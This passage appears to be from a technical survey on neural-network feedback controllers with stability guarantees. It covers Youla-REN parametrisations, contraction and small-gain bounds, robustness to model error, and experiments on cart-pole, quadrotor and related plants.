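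The recurrent equilibrium network of the previous section can supply such a Q. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, start from an LMI that guarantees contraction. Instead of searching for weights that satisfy it, they build the LMI's matrix as

H = XᵀX + εI,

which is positive definite for every X, and then read the network's weights off the blocks of H. Gradient descent adjusts X and the remaining free parameters, with no constraint on any of them.

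A network with one state and no activations shows how this works. H is then a 2×2 matrix, and the construction sets the recurrent weight to

a = 2h₁₂/(h₁₁ + h₂₂).

Because H is positive definite, |h₁₂| is less than √(h₁₁h₂₂), which is at most (h₁₁ + h₂₂)/2. So |a| < 1 for any four numbers in X. For example, X = [[3, −1], [2, 5]] and a negligible ε give a = 14/39, or about 0.36. In a full network, H also contains the weights of the activations and their multipliers.

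Wang, Barbara and colleagues call the combination a Youla-REN. They prove that these networks can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz Q as closely as desired on bounded inputs. They also extend the argument about linear controllers by showing that, for a linear plant, the construction with a contracting and Lipschitz Q yields exactly the controllers that make the loop contracting and Lipschitz. The construction therefore excludes the tanh controllers that Ger and Barak train for the double integrator, because their bounded force cannot produce the global exponential decay that contraction requires. As with the linear paths in the previous section, the proof no longer holds if the actuator saturates.

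Wang and colleagues compared the Youla-REN with the projection method of Gu and colleagues on a linearised cart and pole, using ten random seeds and two cost functions, one quadratic and one with a heavy penalty on forces above 2. The Youla-REN reached the lowest final cost in the fewest epochs, while the projected network seemed to settle in local minima after its first projection. Each epoch took the Youla-REN 0.03 seconds with 20 neurons and 0.18 seconds with 140, compared with 0.64 and 36.8 seconds for the projection method.

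### Nonlinear plants and unknown disturbances

In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine which of these results still hold when the plant is nonlinear. All of them hold if the controller measures the whole state exactly, because the prediction error is then the last disturbance, which Q's output cannot change. A contracting and Lipschitz Q gives a contracting and Lipschitz loop, and every such loop can be obtained from such a Q.

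If the controller measures only part of a nonlinear plant's state, contraction can fail. Their counterexample is the plant

x_{t+1} = 0.5|x_t| + u_t + w_t,

here without the reference signal they include. The observer is a copy of the plant without the disturbance w, the base controller applies no force, and Q(ỹ) = min(2.5 − 5ỹ, 0). Plant, observer and Q are each contracting. With a constant disturbance of 2, however, starting from x = 0 and x̂ = −1 leads to a steady state at −1.44, whereas starting from x = −1 and x̂ = 0 leads to an endless cycle through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. The loop does not forget where it started.

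The absolute value in the plant lets Q influence its own input. In a linear plant the force cancels from the estimation error, but here the error grows or shrinks depending on the signs of x and x̂, and the force affects both. Q's influence is limited because |x| and |x̂| never differ by more than x and x̂ do. However strongly Q reacts, the prediction error satisfies |ỹ_{t+1}| ≤ 0.5|ỹ_t| + 2 and eventually stays at or below 4.

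Barbara and colleagues prove a general version for a contracting and correct observer, a base controller that makes the loop contracting, and a contracting and Lipschitz Q. Trajectories then stay in a tube around the undisturbed one, with a radius proportional to the largest disturbance, a property they call d-tube contraction. Without disturbances, the tube shrinks to the undisturbed trajectory. The older guarantee that finite disturbances cause finite responses still holds in full. A narrow tube may be enough for a task such as bringing a mass to rest under small noise, but it is a weaker guarantee for a controller that must behave the same way after every start.

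### Rewards that ignore stability, and short episodes

The plant in the same paper's first experiment has three states, of which the controller measures two. The cost per step is the size of the force, |u|, plus 500 times any excess of |u| over a soft limit, so applying no force would minimise the cost but leave the plant unstable. Over ten random seeds, the Youla-REN lowered the cost well below that of the base controller, mostly by keeping the force small and within the limit, and the loop stayed stable. With an unconstrained network, the designer would have to add and tune a reward term for stability.

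In their second experiment, Barbara and colleagues used Doyle's plant, whose optimal controller lies close to the edge of the stabilising set. They started from a deliberately mistuned LQG controller and trained on 100-second episodes with 0.01-second steps. They compared their design with a "residual" controller that had the same base controller and type of network, but whose network received the raw reading y instead of the prediction error.

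The Youla-REN converged smoothly to nearly the optimal cost. The residual controllers stayed well above it, and their cost varied widely during training. At epoch 687, one of them was plainly unstable. At epochs 1,500 and 4,000, residual controllers beat the base controller over the length of a training episode but diverged in longer tests. As described earlier, a finite-episode loss can miss this kind of instability. The Youla form removes this weakness because its stability does not depend on the loss.

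The Youla-REN does not remove the fragility that Doyle found. The simulated plant matched the observer's model except for noise. A Youla-REN that approaches the optimal LQG controller also approaches that controller's tiny gain margins.

### How model error reconnects Q to the loop

Suppose the true plant has the matrices A + ΔA and B + ΔB, while the observer uses A and B. As in Doyle's example, the force then no longer cancels from the estimation error:

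e_{t+1} = (A − LC)e_t + ΔA x_t + ΔB u_t.

The zeros in the bottom row of P disappear. Q's force now changes the prediction error, which changes Q's next force, and this new loop can be unstable even though Q is stable.

Limiting Q's gain restores the guarantee. Let α be the gain from v to ỹ, meaning the largest factor by which the plant, base controller and observer together can amplify a signal on that path. Wang and Manchester (2021) apply the small-gain theorem in *Youla-REN*. If Q has a Lipschitz bound γ < 1/α, a signal shrinks on every trip around the loop, and the loop is contracting. With an exact model, α is zero and γ can be any finite number.

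In the double-integrator example, let the true force be 10% stronger than the model assumes. The transfer function from v to ỹ becomes

0.1(λ − 1)²/((λ − 0.5)⁴ + 0.05λ − 0.04375),

and its largest absolute value on the unit circle is 0.23. Any contracting Q with a Lipschitz bound below 4.3 is therefore safe. For a plain gain D the loop is in fact stable from −7.4 to 4.9, so the bound is cautious but not wildly so. At D = 10, the spectral radius is 0.5 with the exact model and 1.13 with the stronger force.

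*Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (2024) gives a corresponding rule for nonlinear plants with full state measurement. If F is the stable or already stabilised plant, Δ the model error and M the trainable system, the loop is stable when

γ(M) < 1/(γ(Δ)(γ(F) + 1)),

where γ( ) denotes the gain of each. Applying the small-gain theorem directly to plant and controller would limit the controller's gain to 1/γ(F) even with a perfect model. Predicting the plant's motion and subtracting it makes the limit depend on the size of the model error instead. The designer still has to know a bound on that error, and no amount of training on the nominal model supplies one.

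#### A cart and pole of unknown mass

The third experiment of Barbara and colleagues tests such a bound. The pole is 10 metres long and has a mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, while the observer assumes 0.2 kg. They chose a base controller that stabilises the whole range, computed a gain limit for Q, and trained on batches of 64 random masses. They compared this with a residual controller that used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common gated network, without a gain limit.

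The Youla-REN stayed stable at every mass tested, and its control cost came close to that of a time-invariant LQG controller given the true mass. The LSTM controllers often became unstable during training. One that performed well within the training horizon diverged at small pole masses in longer tests. LSTMs without any base controller sometimes reached a similar cost after many more epochs, but the best of them also diverged in long tests. Barbara and colleagues tuned the learning rates but acknowledge that longer episodes or further tuning might yield a stable black-box controller.

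They also removed parts of the design one at a time. A linear Q levelled off at a much higher cost, as did a residual controller with a gain limit strict enough to guarantee stability. The published settings show why. At every frequency, the Youla form allows about 230 times the gain that the residual form does, because Q's force affects the prediction error much less than the raw reading. A fixed filter before the trainable network also helps by making the limit on Q depend on frequency. Without the filter, Q's gain could be at most 120 at every frequency. The filter lowers that limit to about 0.04 for the slowest signals but raises it to around 3,000 for the fastest, which lets the network correct sudden tilts of the pole.

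Wang and Manchester's earlier test varied the pole mass from 0.2 to 2 kg, with full state measurement and a limit of 60. After 250 epochs, the Youla-REN's cost was 0.55% above that of optimal controllers that were given each mass. With an LSTM as Q, which removes the guaranteed limit, the cost was 7.7% above optimal at the end of training and 16.1% above on conditions outside the training range. A plain ReLU network used as Q produced an unstable controller.

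#### A real quadrotor

In *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, Pries and Ryll (2025) added a recurrent equilibrium network to a standard quadrotor controller and trained it in simulation with the nominal mass. On 30 simulated trajectories, the combined controller never crashed when the drone was 30% lighter or heavier than the model. The base controller alone crashed on 3% of the trajectories with the lighter drone and 7% with the heavier one, and a nonlinear predictive controller crashed on 3% and 10%. On a real drone in strong artificial wind, the combined controller also had a lower tracking error than both.

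The nominal proof does not fully explain the useful robustness in these results. Pries and Ryll note that model error creates a feedback path through Q and that stability then requires a Lipschitz bound. The proof also does not cover rotor limits, because it assumes a base controller that keeps the loop contracting. Under a 15-newton side force, about twice the drone's weight, the drone crashed on 3% of the trajectories with the new controller.

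### State-space controllers and other recent designs

Recurrent equilibrium networks have to process a sequence one step at a time. Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, use state-space models instead, which alternate linear recurrent layers with memoryless nonlinear functions. Each recurrent layer has a diagonal matrix with eigenvalues

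λ = exp(−exp(μ) + i·exp(θ)).

Each diagonal entry of the recurrence matrix has absolute value exp(−exp(μ)), which is below 1 for every real μ. Scaling the remaining weights then keeps the gain of the whole controller below a chosen limit for all parameter values. Diagonal recurrences also allow a computer to process a long sequence in parallel.

Zakwan and colleagues apply the small-gain theorem directly, so the plant must have a finite gain. For a wheeled robot they compute a gain of 18.573 and limit the controller's gain to just under 1/18.573. Four simulated robots reached their goals without collisions. But the robot model as printed adds each velocity command to the position, so a single pulse shifts the robot permanently. If the controller measures position, the sum of squared readings is then infinite and the plant has no finite gain. In that case the theorem applies only after another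 controller has stabilised the plant. The double integrator also has no finite gain. State-space models with a limited gain could still serve as Q, where the limit protects against model error.

Several related designs start from a plant that is already stable and add constraints. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) projects the learned input onto a permitted set, and *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) trains a stable operator with limits on inputs and states. In *Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2026), the added input is a magnitude times a direction. A linear recurrent unit computes the magnitude from the initial state alone, so the magnitude decays over time. The direction can be any bounded function of the current state without threatening stability. However, once the magnitude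 has decayed, only the base controller responds to new disturbances.

All these guarantees hold for any fixed weights. If the weights change while the controller is running, switching between individually stable Qs can still amplify a signal, just as switching between stable matrices can. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) therefore permits an update only when the update satisfies a condition on gains. The condition does not include margins for model error, which the paper leaves to future work.
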